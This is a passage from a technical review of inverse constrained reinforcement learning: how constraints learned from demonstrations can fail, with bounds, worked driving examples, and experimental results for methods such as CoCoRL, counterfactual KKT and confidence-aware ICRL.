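Nobody can check that $\hat c$ is accurate everywhere. What a data set of demonstrations can measure, at best, is the average error on the states and actions that the experts visited. Let $\rho_E(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the experts spend on a state-action pair and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ the share that the new policy spends there. If the average error under $\rho_E$ is $\varepsilon$, and the new policy never spends more than $\kappa$ times as long on any pair as the experts did, then

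$$\big|J(\pi,\hat c)-J(\pi,c^*)\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\big|\hat c(s,a)-c^*(s,a)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first inequality rewrites the discounted sum as a weighted average over states and actions, and the second replaces each weight $\rho_\pi$ by $\kappa\rho_E$.

Suppose expert drivers tailgate 1 per cent of the time. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of 1 for each such step, their total cost is 1, well within a budget of 5. The learned cost wrongly scores tailgating as 0 but is otherwise correct, so its average error on the experts' data is only 0.01. A policy trained for speed then tailgates half the time. Its total learned cost is 0, but its total true cost is 50. The ratio $\kappa$ is also 50, so in this example the bound equals the actual error.

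If the experts never tailgate, their data contain none of the learned constraint's errors about tailgating, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. For the car whose minimum gap is somewhere between 18 and 30 metres, this happens at every gap below 30 metres, where the demonstrations do not determine the constraint.

Repeated rounds of ICRL can help here, because each round trains the constraint on fresh data from the places where the newest policy goes. Kim and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated four-legged robot. When the hidden rule was a speed limit, the constraint from the first round was too permissive, and the policy's total true cost was 244 above the experts'. By the tenth round it was only 22 above. When the rule was a boundary line, the first constraint was too strict, and the policy was much safer than the experts but earned 569 less reward. The tenth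 policy was still safer than the experts and earned 72 more reward than they did.

Kim and colleagues also tried an earlier method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which estimates the constraint only once, from a fixed collection of higher-reward trajectories. Its final policies exceeded the experts' cost by 135 under the speed limit and by 1,958 under the boundary rule. To handle runs of more than 1,000 steps, Kim and colleagues had to replace the method's search over trajectories with a search over policies, so the comparison is better evidence for repeating the inference than against the original method. All these figures are averages over three training runs.

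### Why optimisation selects underestimated costs

An estimate can be right on average for every action and still be too low for the action that the optimiser picks. Suppose a policy has 20 forbidden actions available, each with a true cost 0.1 above the limit. The learned cost of each contains independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A forbidden action passes if its noise is below $-0.1$, which happens with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one of the 20 passes is

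$$1-(1-0.16)^{20}\approx 0.97 .$$

If the forbidden actions have higher rewards than the permitted ones, the optimiser chooses the highest-reward action that the learned constraint allows. It therefore chooses a forbidden action 97 per cent of the time, even though the constraint rejects 84 per cent of forbidden actions.

A stricter limit helps, but the required margin grows with the number of actions. If the limit is lowered by another 0.1, the chance that at least one forbidden action passes falls from 0.97 to 0.37. Reducing that chance to 0.05 takes a margin of about 0.18 with 20 actions and 0.29 with 1,000. The uniform bound $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ does not depend on the number of actions because it covers whichever action the optimiser selects, but an average error on a test set does not provide such a bound.

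The example assumes independent errors, which makes a violation more likely than in many real cases. A neural network tends to make similar errors for similar actions, so 1,000 neighbouring actions may amount to only a handful of independent chances for a forbidden action to pass. If all the errors were identical, the probability of a violation would fall back to 0.16, but if one forbidden action passed, they all would.

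The training algorithm also selects for underestimated costs, even when the cost at each step is exactly right. It has to predict how much cost will follow each action, and these predictions are noisy too. When a policy exceeds its budget, the update moves it towards actions with low predicted cost. Suppose two actions will both lead to a future cost of 5, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower of the two predictions is 4 in three cases out of four, so it averages 4.5. The algorithm then uses this underestimate to predict the cost of earlier actions, which makes those predictions too low as well.

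In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two standard algorithms for this bias, one of them the damped Lagrangian method that Kim and colleagues use. They compared the predicted cost with the average actual cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low in several environments. These measurements are stronger evidence than the paper's theory for policies trained by gradient steps, because that theory assumes that the predictions are not already too high on average for the policy that the true costs would have produced.

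Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states the agent recently visited. It adds a cost to any state that resembles them, and adjusts the size of that cost by comparing the predictions with sampled trajectories. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations than with existing algorithms, at comparable reward.

In all of this work the agent observes the true cost of each step. With a learned constraint, MICE would store only the states that $\hat c$ marks as costly. If $\hat c$ wrongly permits a state, that state never enters the memory, however often the agent visits it. MICE can therefore correct errors in the prediction of future learned cost, but not errors in the learned cost itself.

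### A guarantee relative to the experts

Kim and colleagues prove a bound on violations that does not require $\hat c$ to be close to $c^*$. They treat constraint learning as a game between two algorithms. In each round, the first algorithm finds the highest-reward policy whose cost under the current constraint is no higher than the experts'. The second then chooses, from an assumed family, the constraint under which the cost of all the policies so far most exceeds the experts'. A penalty on sudden changes keeps the second algorithm's choices stable.

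The quality of the second algorithm's choices is its regret: how much better the best single constraint, chosen with hindsight, would have separated the policies from the experts. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average regret per round and per time step, and $T$ the length of a run. The theorem states that at least one of the policies $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,T\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r),$$

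where $\pi_E$ is the expert policy. It earns at least as much as the experts and its true cost exceeds theirs by at most $\bar\epsilon T$. Since the average regret of a suitable algorithm tends to zero, enough rounds make the excess as small as desired.

The proof is short.

1. The experts satisfy their own budget under any constraint. The best policy within that budget must therefore earn at least as much as they do.
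2. The true constraint belongs to the family. The best constraint in hindsight therefore separates the policies from the experts at least as well as the true one.
3. Under the constraint of its own round, no policy costs more than the experts. So any excess under the true constraint counts as regret, and the average excess over all rounds is at most $\bar\epsilon T$.
4. If the average is at most $\bar\epsilon T$, at least one policy is too.

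The last step doesn't identify which policy meets the bound, and Kim and colleagues' algorithm picks one by its performance on validation data, which contain no true costs. Drawing one of the policies at random for each run removes the need to find the right one. The expected cost of this mixture is exactly the policies' average cost, so it meets the bound, but single runs may still use a policy that exceeds it.

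The guarantee is relative to the expert demonstrators, so if they occasionally break the rule, the learner may break it about as often. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so it does not rule out a disastrous run. The experts do not have to be optimal. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions, the method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the learned policy was as safe as the noisy experts and achieved higher reward.

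The bound depends mainly on four assumptions: the true constraint lies in the assumed family, the new policy performs the same task under the same dynamics, each round solves its constrained problem exactly, and the expected costs are known without sampling error. If the first assumption fails but the family contains a constraint within $\alpha$ of the true one everywhere, the bound grows by at most $2\alpha T$, with $\alpha T$ for the policy and $\alpha T$ for the experts. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, that is 20. The effect of violating the second assumption has no similar limit, because the game tests the constraint only against policies that pursue one particular reward, and a new reward can lead the policy to states that no round has examined.

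### How much data the guarantee needs

Kim and colleagues say openly that they ignore sampling error. A standard concentration inequality gives an idea of what this leaves out. With $n$ independent demonstrations, costs between 0 and 1 and a family of $M$ candidate constraints, the estimate of the experts' average cost per step is accurate for all candidates at once, with probability $1-\delta$, to within

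$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 1,000 candidates, a confidence of 95 per cent and the 20 demonstrations that Kim and colleagues used for each rule, the error bound is 0.51, about half of the whole range. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 2,100 demonstrations, and still allows an error of 50 in the total cost of a 1,000-step run. The formula describes the worst case, and the experiments did better with 20 demonstrations because the constraint family was so narrow. That reason for ignoring the sampling error does not apply to a flexible network.

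For new tasks from the same distribution, the bound on the average excess cost contains an extra term $3\epsilon T$, where $\epsilon$ measures how accurately, per time step, the sampled tasks represent the whole distribution. With the constants in Kim and colleagues' proof, reaching $\epsilon=0.1$ for 1,000 candidates at 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,100 tasks. Even then, the extra term is 300 for a run of 1,000 steps. Their maze experiment worked well with ten tasks, so the theorem does not explain its success.

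Training the policy also requires data. Ni and Kamgarpour cite a lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning without earlier training on related tasks. Finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best takes a number of samples at least proportional to $|S||A|/\epsilon^2$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. Some methods that also stay safe while they learn keep this rate by building a model of the dynamics. One method that doesn't build a model needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ samples, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. All of these methods observe the cost directly. ICRL instead has to solve a constrained training problem in every round, using a cost function that the next round will replace.

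### Measured violations

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the first common test for these methods, uses hand-written constraints and artificial experts. Its simulated robots earn reward for the distance they travel but must not pass a certain position, and its highway cars have limits on speed and distance. In the standard setting, the demonstrations include only runs without a violation.

Liu and colleagues compared three methods that use a point estimate of the constraint. The first trains a plain classifier to separate expert behaviour from the learner's, and the second uses maximum likelihood. Both then apply the Lagrangian method. The third adds the logarithm of a permissibility score to the reward. The penalty grows without limit as the score approaches zero, so this method needs no Lagrange multiplier. Liu and colleagues also introduced VICRL, which learns a distribution over constraints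 instead of a single one.

Papadopoulos and Vouros replaced the artificial experts with people. They recorded 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, in which a robot has to reach goals, circle within a boundary, press buttons or push a box. None of the 160 demonstrations incurred any cost. They trained policies on these demonstrations with several methods, using three random seeds for each, and ran each policy for 40 test episodes.

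Their own method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to occur in the demonstrations, rather than inferring an explicit constraint. The agent receives the ordinary reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also discourages the predicted value of an unfamiliar state from exceeding that of a similar demonstrated one, so that a high reward in the unfamiliar state cannot easily attract the policy. The table gives the average reward and, after the slash, the average cost per episode.

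| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| No constraint (SAC) | 27.5 / 49 | 58.8 / 392 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |
| ICRL, its own settings | 23.2 / 63 | 28.4 / 178 | 0.3 / 222 | 0.0 / 203 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | −0.5 / 43 | 8.2 / 34 | −15.8 / 146 | 1.2 / 179 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
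| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |

ICRL, the point-estimate method in the table, had costs between 34 and 222 after learning from demonstrations with zero cost. On the goal task, ICRL with its own settings had a higher cost than unconstrained SAC. That comparison is a little unfair because ICRL builds on PPO, which had a cost of 61 without a constraint. The learned constraint made no measurable difference to that cost.

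SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30 and 92 per cent compared with SAC and had a lower cost than ICRL on all four tasks, but it was still not safe in absolute terms. On the button and push tasks its reward was negative, while people earned 14.1 and 7.5, so part of its low cost may come from failing to do the task. Its cost on the button task also varied widely across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 73 and a mean of 70.

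The cap on the value of unfamiliar states seems to make SafeQIL more consistent rather than safer. On the goal task, removing the cap lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 but raised the standard deviation from 3 to 14. SafeQIL learns by trying actions in the environment, so it can also violate the constraint during training.

### Learning the constraint without unsafe data

Counterfactual KKT, Zhang and colleagues' method, avoids this trial and error while learning the constraint by searching for higher-reward alternatives inside a learned model. It randomly perturbs the actions in 24-step segments of the demonstrations. If a perturbed segment would have earned more than the original, including the estimated reward after the last step, the method treats it as a probable violation. This inference is certain if the expert is optimal, the model is perfect and the estimate of future reward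 is exact, because a legal alternative with a higher reward would contradict the expert's optimality.

The assumption that the selected alternatives violate the constraint was nearly right in practice. When Zhang and colleagues checked them against the true constraint, between 92 and 100 per cent contained at least one violation, depending on the task. A second part of the training objective uses the optimality conditions from inverse optimal control, so that the demonstrations also help to locate the constraint boundary.

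The tests of the learned constraints used five simulated robots, with 10 random seeds and episodes of 1,000 steps. The main comparison was ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed data but needs examples of possibly unsafe behaviour. The table shows the average number of steps in violation and, after the slash, the average reward. The last column is for a variant that learns only from the perturbed trajectories.

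| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE, violations | Counterfactual KKT | Perturbed trajectories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 / 1130 | 16.6 / 246 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 / 2449 | 163.4 / 276 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 / 454 | 2.1 / 112 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 / 2338 | 0.0 / −3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 / 410 | 0.0 / −6 |

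Counterfactual KKT had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE, depending on the robot. Its reward was lower on the first ant (1,130 against 1,257) but higher on the second (2,449 against 2,265). The walker still broke its speed limit on 7 per cent of steps.

The constraint learner was trained on only 50,000 steps of safe expert data. To compare the methods on equal terms, Zhang and colleagues trained every policy in the table on another 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour, after removing the steps that the learned constraint rejected. The tests therefore support learning a constraint without unsafe data, but they do not yet show that a complete system can be trained without it.

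The variant in the last column ranked unsafe states above safe ones better than any other variant, but its threshold was too strict and rejected every step in the additional data. Two robots never broke the rule because they hardly did anything. The second ant was in violation for 163 steps, twice as many as with ICSDICE. With every step filtered out, the policy had nothing left to learn from, and an untrained policy can easily break the rule. A very strict constraint makes a policy safer only if the training data still contains some permitted behaviour.

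Other errors affect the policy less directly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact reward with a neural network that predicted it, violations rose from 15 to 89 steps for the second ant and from 54 to 134 for the half-cheetah. The optimality conditions depend on the reward's slope, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the reward well. Training the network to match both the reward and its slope brought violations back down to 51 steps for the half-cheetah, but only to 67 for the ant.

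In four simulated mazes, a planner using the constraints from counterfactual KKT spent between 4 and 9 per cent of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 per cent with ICSDICE. Even with the true constraint, the same planner spent up to 6 per cent of its time there, because the controller following the planned route cut corners.

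## Allowing only what the demonstrations prove safe

A point estimate of the constraint can permit behaviour that the true constraint forbids, and an optimiser tends to find that behaviour. The strictest remedy is to permit only what the demonstrations prove safe. The policy may lose a lot of reward, but it violates the true constraint only if an assumption behind the proof is false.

### The convex hull of the demonstrations

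Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, apply this idea to whole policies. They describe each step by $d$ features, numbers between 0 and 1 that form a vector $\mathbf{f}(s,a)$. A policy's feature vector contains the expected discounted totals:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

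Suppose a car has two features. The first is 1 on every step above the speed limit, and the second is 1 on every step spent tailgating. With a discount factor of 0.9, each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 10. A driver with totals $(2,6)$ speeds a little and tailgates a lot.

The true constraint consists of any number of limits $\phi_j\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)\le\xi_j$, each on a weighted sum of the features. The learner knows neither the weights $\phi_j$ nor the thresholds $\xi_j$, nor how many limits there are. It doesn't need to know the experts' rewards either, which most ICRL methods require. The method has four steps:

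1. Compute the feature vector of each of the $k$ expert policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$.
2. Form the convex hull of these vectors, which contains all their weighted averages. The safe set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every policy whose feature vector equals $\lambda_1\mathbf{f}(\pi_1)+\dots+\lambda_k\mathbf{f}(\pi_k)$ for some shares $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ that are never negative and add up to one.
3. Find the flat faces of the hull. Each face is a linear inequality in the features, so it gives a cost function and a threshold.
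4. Pass these costs and the reward for the new task to an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm.

The theorem states that every policy in $\mathcal{S}$ satisfies the true constraint. The proof takes one line:

$$\phi_j\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,\phi_j\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)\le\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j .$$

Each expert stays within the limit, so any weighted average of the experts does too. This holds even if the experts aren't good at their tasks.

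If one expert is at $(2,6)$ and another at $(6,2)$, the hull is the line segment between them, with $(4,4)$ at its midpoint. A policy at $(4,4)$ therefore respects every linear limit that both experts respect. A policy at $(3,3)$ speeds and tailgates less than one at $(4,4)$, but the method still forbids it because it does not assume that less of a feature is safer. That assumption seems reasonable for tailgating but can fail for other features. If the features counted steps spent braking and signalling, for example, the true rule might require a total of at least 8, and $(3,3)$ would break it.

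A third expert at $(2,2)$ would prove $(3,3)$ safe, because the hull would become a triangle containing that point. The third step would then produce the limits $x\ge2$, $y\ge2$ and $x+y\le8$. This expert is unnecessary if an engineer knows that every feature is harmful. In that case the weights are never negative, so the weighted sum of features at $(3,3)$ cannot exceed the sum at $(4,4)$. Lindner and colleagues do not assume that every feature is harmful.

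### Why the hull cannot be larger

Lindner and colleagues also prove that $\mathcal{S}$ is the largest set with this guarantee. For any policy outside the hull, some constraint forbids it and still fits all the demonstrations. One such constraint uses the faces of the hull as its limits. The experts satisfy all of these limits, and the policy outside breaks at least one. The experts are also optimal under this constraint if their unknown rewards are zero everywhere. The hull is therefore the set of policies that every consistent constraint allows, provided the assumed family contains all linear limits on the features.

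Stronger assumptions about the experts do not enlarge the hull, but they let the learner prove that some policies are unsafe. Suppose the experts are optimal and their rewards are weighted sums of the features. If the driver at $(2,6)$ earns more there than she would at $(6,2)$, she would earn still more at $(1,7)$, further along the same line. She did not choose $(1,7)$, so if the car can reach it, the constraint must forbid it. The points $(3,3)$ and $(5,5)$ remain undecided. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a learner requesting more demonstrations could start from such undecided policies.

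### Safe states under an assumed shape

The hull limits a policy's averages, but planning usually requires knowing which individual states are safe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) divides the space into cells and assumes that the demonstrators minimise a known cost, such as path length. Any trajectory that completes the task at a lower cost than a demonstration must then break the constraint somewhere.

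One example is a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area. About 34 million forbidden sets are possible at the start. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256, and the trajectories that score better than the demonstrations reduce them to three. But those trajectories only help to prove cells forbidden. They never rule out that an unvisited cell is forbidden, so the method can prove only the visited cells safe.

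In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) assume a shape for the constraint so that they can prove more states safe. To test a state, they use a solver to search for a constraint of that shape that forbids the state but still fits the data, meaning that it allows every demonstration and forbids some part of every lower-cost trajectory. If the solver proves that no such constraint exists, the state belongs to the guaranteed-safe set. This is sound if the true constraint has the assumed shape, because the true constraint always fits the data and so cannot forbid the state.

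The result depends heavily on that shape. Suppose the coordinates now describe single states, and the demonstrators visited $(2,6)$ and $(6,2)$.

| Assumed shape of the safe region | States proven safe |
|---|---|
| Any shape | The two visited states |
| Convex | The line segment between them |
| A rectangle with sides parallel to the axes | The whole square from 2 to 6, including $(3,3)$ and $(5,5)$ |

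If the true rule is $x+y\le8$, the rectangle assumption wrongly certifies $(5,5)$, and the two visited states give no warning.

When the shape of the forbidden region is unknown, Chou and colleagues model it as a union of boxes and add boxes until the model fits the data. With too few boxes, the guarantee fails. This could have happened with the earlier robot arm if it had never bumped into the unmodelled obstacle. They acknowledge that data alone cannot give an upper limit on the number of boxes needed, because the demonstrations may never touch some part of the constraint.

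Allowing more boxes than the true constraint needs preserves the guarantee, because the extra boxes can be empty and the true constraint is still in the family. Chou and colleagues warn that the guaranteed-safe set may then be small. If the boxes have no minimum size, the set contains only visited states. For example, when two boxes fit the data and the family allows three, the third can be tiny and cover any unvisited state. Without a minimum size, the method can prove an unvisited state safe only if it uses the smallest number of boxes that fits the data, and the proof is valid only if the true constraint needs no more than that.

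In one experiment, the unsafe region was a U shape made of three boxes. After two demonstrations, the algorithm still used two boxes, which also covered some safe space, so the learned constraint was too restrictive. The third demonstration forced it to add a third box, which removed the error. Another experiment used a simulated seven-joint arm with limits on the position and tilt of its hand. With the right constraint shape given in advance, seven optimal demonstrations were enough to produce a guaranteed-safe set that closely matched the true safe set and included nothing unsafe. Chou and colleagues chose demonstrations that were informative about the constraint, so arbitrary recordings would probably prove less.

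### When a premise is false

The convex-hull proof requires that the experts are safe. Suppose the true limit is $x+y\le8$ and the data include a reckless driver at $(8,8)$. The hull then contains $(6,6)$, whose total of 12 exceeds the limit, and the learner may copy the reckless driver if the new task rewards speed. The method cannot detect the mistake because it assumes only that the experts are safe.

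The features must also be complete, meaning that every true cost is a weighted sum of them. Suppose speeding and tailgating are dangerous only in combination, and the experts never do both at once. A new policy at $(4,4)$ could do both at once for all 4 discounted steps, which would violate the true constraint even though the policy is inside the hull. A third feature for doing both at once would solve this problem, because the experts would then be at $(2,6,0)$ and $(6,2,0)$ and the new policy at $(4,4,4)$, outside the hull.

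With finitely many states and actions, an engineer can guarantee completeness by using one feature for each state-action pair. The hull then excludes every pair that no expert used.

The safety guarantee can still hold when the dynamics change. The proof uses only the feature averages, so a policy whose averages on an icy road lie in the hull is safe there, as long as the costs and thresholds have not changed. The engineer has to compute those averages for ice, since a dry-road simulator gives the wrong ones. On ice, the averages of an expert's own policy may fall outside the hull because the car slides closer to the vehicle in front, and there may be no policy whose averages fall inside it. If ice also changes the true limit, for example by making a longer gap necessary, the guarantee no longer applies.

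### Averages from a limited number of trips

The theorem assumes exact averages, but engineers have to estimate them from recorded trips. Lindner and colleagues show that the guarantee then weakens in two ways. A policy in the estimated hull may exceed a limit by up to $\varepsilon$, and even this holds only with probability $1-\delta$. For $m$ limits and $k$ experts, with costs between 0 and 1 per step, a standard concentration inequality gives a sufficient number of trips per expert:

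$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(mk/\delta)}{2\,\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{2}} .$$

About 480 trips per expert are enough to keep the excess below 1, where the largest possible total is 10, with four limits, 200 experts, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95 per cent confidence. The formula that Lindner and colleagues print gives about 194 trips for the same case with four features, but their proof drops a square when it applies the inequality. Their theorem also assumes that the new policy's averages are known exactly, although in practice the learner has to estimate these too.

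Nobody knows the true limits here, so the budget cannot be tightened by $\varepsilon$. For exact safety with high probability, Lindner and colleagues propose the guaranteed hull, which contains only the points that lie in every hull possible given the estimation errors.

The guaranteed hull can easily be empty. If the experts' averages are $(2,6)$ and $(6,2)$, each uncertain by 0.1, the true segment could run from $(1.9,5.9)$ to $(5.9,1.9)$ or from $(2.1,6.1)$ to $(6.1,2.1)$. These parallel segments share no point, so the method cannot prove any policy safe, not even an expert's. Adding a third expert with averages $(2,2)$ turns the segment into a triangle. The guaranteed hull then contains $(3,3)$ even when every average is uncertain by 0.5, but not $(4,4)$, which lies on the triangle's edge.

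Lindner and colleagues warn that the guaranteed hull may be too cautious when there are few trips per expert, as is usual with human drivers. They suggest adding an assumption in such cases, for example that every recorded trip was safe, not just the average.

### Does the learner only replay the experts?

Kim and colleagues object that this approach forces the learner to replay earlier expert behaviour, so it cannot generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The learner can reach a point in the hull by choosing one of the experts at random for each trip, but any other policy with the same feature averages is also allowed and may earn more reward.

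Whether the learner can earn more than the experts depends on the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, its maximum over the hull is at a corner, and every corner corresponds to an expert, so the learner cannot do better than the best expert. With one feature per state-action pair, every reward is such a sum, so Kim and colleagues are right when the dynamics are unchanged.

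The first experiments by Lindner and colleagues confirm this. They used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals, 10 restricted cells and a feature for each state-action pair. Their method, CoCoRL, always found safe policies, and with more demonstrations the reward of these policies approached the highest that any safe policy could earn. They compared it with an idealised imitator that stores the experts' policies and picks the best one for each new reward. The imitator achieved exactly the same results, even after the goals moved.

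The two methods differed only when the dynamics changed. The experts had acted in grids where a fifth of all moves were random, and the test grids had no random moves. The imitator then broke the limits, while CoCoRL remained safe. This change was favourable because an agent can add random moves to visit each cell as often as the experts did. If the change had added random moves instead of removing them, there might have been no policy in the hull.

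Lindner and colleagues also prove that CoCoRL's loss of reward tends to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. The theorem assumes that the experts are optimal, all rewards are weighted sums of the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the true safe set has ten corners, about 1,060 demonstrations limit the chance of any loss to 5 per cent. The objection still holds, because the loss disappears only once an expert has demonstrated the best corner for the new task.

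A better reply comes from the driving experiments with CoCoRL, in which a simulated car approaches an intersection. The experts turned left or right, and the new task rewarded going straight. The imitator had no demonstrations of going straight to copy and did much worse than CoCoRL, which learned to go straight and stayed within the limits.

CoCoRL could do this because its hull used only four features: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. The simulator's full list has nine features, one of which records going straight. That feature is zero for every expert who turns, so a hull over all nine would have forbidden going straight, no matter how many turning drivers it included. Lindner and colleagues say they shortened the list for simplicity, and that the method also works with all nine features if the demonstrations are more numerous and diverse. In this test, the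 demonstrations would have to include drivers who go straight.

Generalisation was therefore possible because the engineers judged that going straight is not dangerous in itself. If they had left out a feature that mattered, the proof would have failed. Replaying an expert under unchanged dynamics needs no such judgement, because the copy is as safe as the expert in every respect, including those the features leave out.

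CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards in the driving tests. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in the hull, and the car used a hand-written controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward. Every policy the optimiser did find in the hull met the simulator's safety limits, but those limits allow collisions on up to 5 per cent of steps and speeding on up to 20 per cent.

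Lindner and colleagues also tested several versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which express the constraint as a penalty in the reward. The resulting cars avoided most crashes but violated the speed limit and the required distance when these conflicted with the reward. In the grids, even a version given the experts' rewards was unsafe. A penalty can fail, for example, when a rule allows each of two actions at most half the time. The only policy that obeys this rule chooses each action with probability one half. A reward that makes this policy optimal must value both actions equally, so always taking the same action is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

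The method of Kim and colleagues avoids replay by relying on an assumed family of constraints, but a mistake in that family can make the new behaviour unsafe, as a missing feature can in CoCoRL. Its guarantee for new tasks holds only on average, whereas the hull's holds for each task.

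## What a confidence level on a learned constraint promises

A car that uses only the gaps that demonstrations prove safe has to stay 30 metres behind the vehicle in front. An engineer who accepts a small, stated chance of error can allow shorter gaps. To state that chance, the engineer needs a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible constraints given the demonstrations. Under the posterior in the car example, the true minimum gap is equally likely to be anywhere between 18 and 30 metres. The car needs a single minimum, so the engineer has to reduce the posterior to one number.

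### The mean and the quantile

The posterior mean is 24 metres. A car that keeps this gap breaks the true constraint with probability $(30-24)/12=0.5$. If the true minimum were instead 30 metres with probability 0.7 and 18 metres with probability 0.3, the mean would be 26.4 metres, and a car that kept that gap would break the constraint with probability 0.7. An engineer who knows only that a constraint is a posterior mean therefore cannot tell how likely it is to be strict enough.

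Choosing a quantile fixes that probability in advance. The 90 per cent quantile is the gap that is long enough with probability 0.9. Setting $(30-g)/12=0.1$ gives $g=28.8$ metres, which is 4.8 metres more than the mean and 1.2 metres less than the gap that is certain to be safe.

The choice between them can change the route a planner takes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small grid in which a single demonstration leaves the reward of one tile unknown. A planner that maximises the mean reward crosses that tile, because it values the move at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. If it instead uses the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of the move drops to 2.7 and it takes the detour. The posterior in this example is over rewards, but the same reasoning applies to constraints.

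A method can compute a posterior over constraints without using it to provide a confidence level. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a Bayesian method for grids that samples candidate sets of forbidden states, drawing a set more often the better it explains the demonstrations. The method then returns either the most probable set or the average over the samples, and neither comes with a confidence level.

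### Confidence-aware ICRL

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with a quantile. The user supplies expert trajectories and a confidence level $p$. The method is meant to output a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability at least $p$.

The method scores the feasibility $\phi(\xi)$ of each trajectory $\xi$. In the paper's lane-change example, this is the fraction of people who would judge the trajectory safe. The exact fraction is unknown, so the method models it with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown fraction. The distribution's two parameters are the number of "safe" judgements plus one and the number of "unsafe" judgements plus one.

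Suppose 7 out of 8 people judge one lane change safe, and 79 out of 98 judge another safe. The distributions for the true fraction of people who would judge each one safe are Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20). Both have a mean of 0.8, but with 90 per cent confidence the fraction is above 0.63 in the first case and above 0.75 in the second, so the larger sample supports a less cautious estimate. A lower feasibility estimate makes the constraint stricter, so the method uses the lower quantile $\phi^*(\xi)$, which the true fraction exceeds with probability $p$.

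A neural network produces the two Beta parameters. It compares a trajectory with each expert trajectory in turn and gives two numbers between 0 and 1 for each comparison, which act as fractional votes for "feasible" and "infeasible". Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to earn reward while keeping its expected infeasibility, $1-\phi^*$, within a small budget. (The printed algorithm puts the upper limit on $\phi^*$ itself, which would require infeasible trajectories and is presumably a slip.)
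2. Adjust the network so that the experts' trajectories become more probable relative to those of the policy.
3. Recompute $\phi^*$ at the chosen confidence level.

The second step maximises

$$\prod_{\xi\in D}\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\phi^*(\xi)}{Z},$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $R(\xi)$ is a trajectory's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly experts prefer reward. $Z$ is the total of $e^{\beta R}\phi^*$ over all possible trajectories.

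This is maximum likelihood with a quantile in place of the usual feasibility score, and it does not compute a posterior by Bayes' rule. The Beta distribution enters the formula only through $\phi^*$, and any constant that multiplies every $\phi^*$ cancels with the same constant in $Z$. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore reach the same best fit, apart from a constant factor, at 30 per cent confidence as at 90 per cent.

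The confidence level must then affect the policy in other ways. When the number of votes is limited, the quantile still depends on $p$. If 150 expert trajectories all vote fully for "feasible", the distribution is Beta(151, 1) and $\phi^*=(1-p)^{1/151}$, which is 0.998 at 30 per cent confidence and 0.985 at 90 per cent. This difference affects a policy with a tight budget for infeasibility. The level also matters at the start of training, when the network has learned little and a low quantile makes the policy cautious. Subramanian and colleagues report that a high confidence level makes their method more conservative from the beginning. Raising $p$ therefore pushes the policy towards caution, but the training objective gives no reason to expect that the resulting constraint is strict enough with probability exactly $p$.

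### Are there enough demonstrations?

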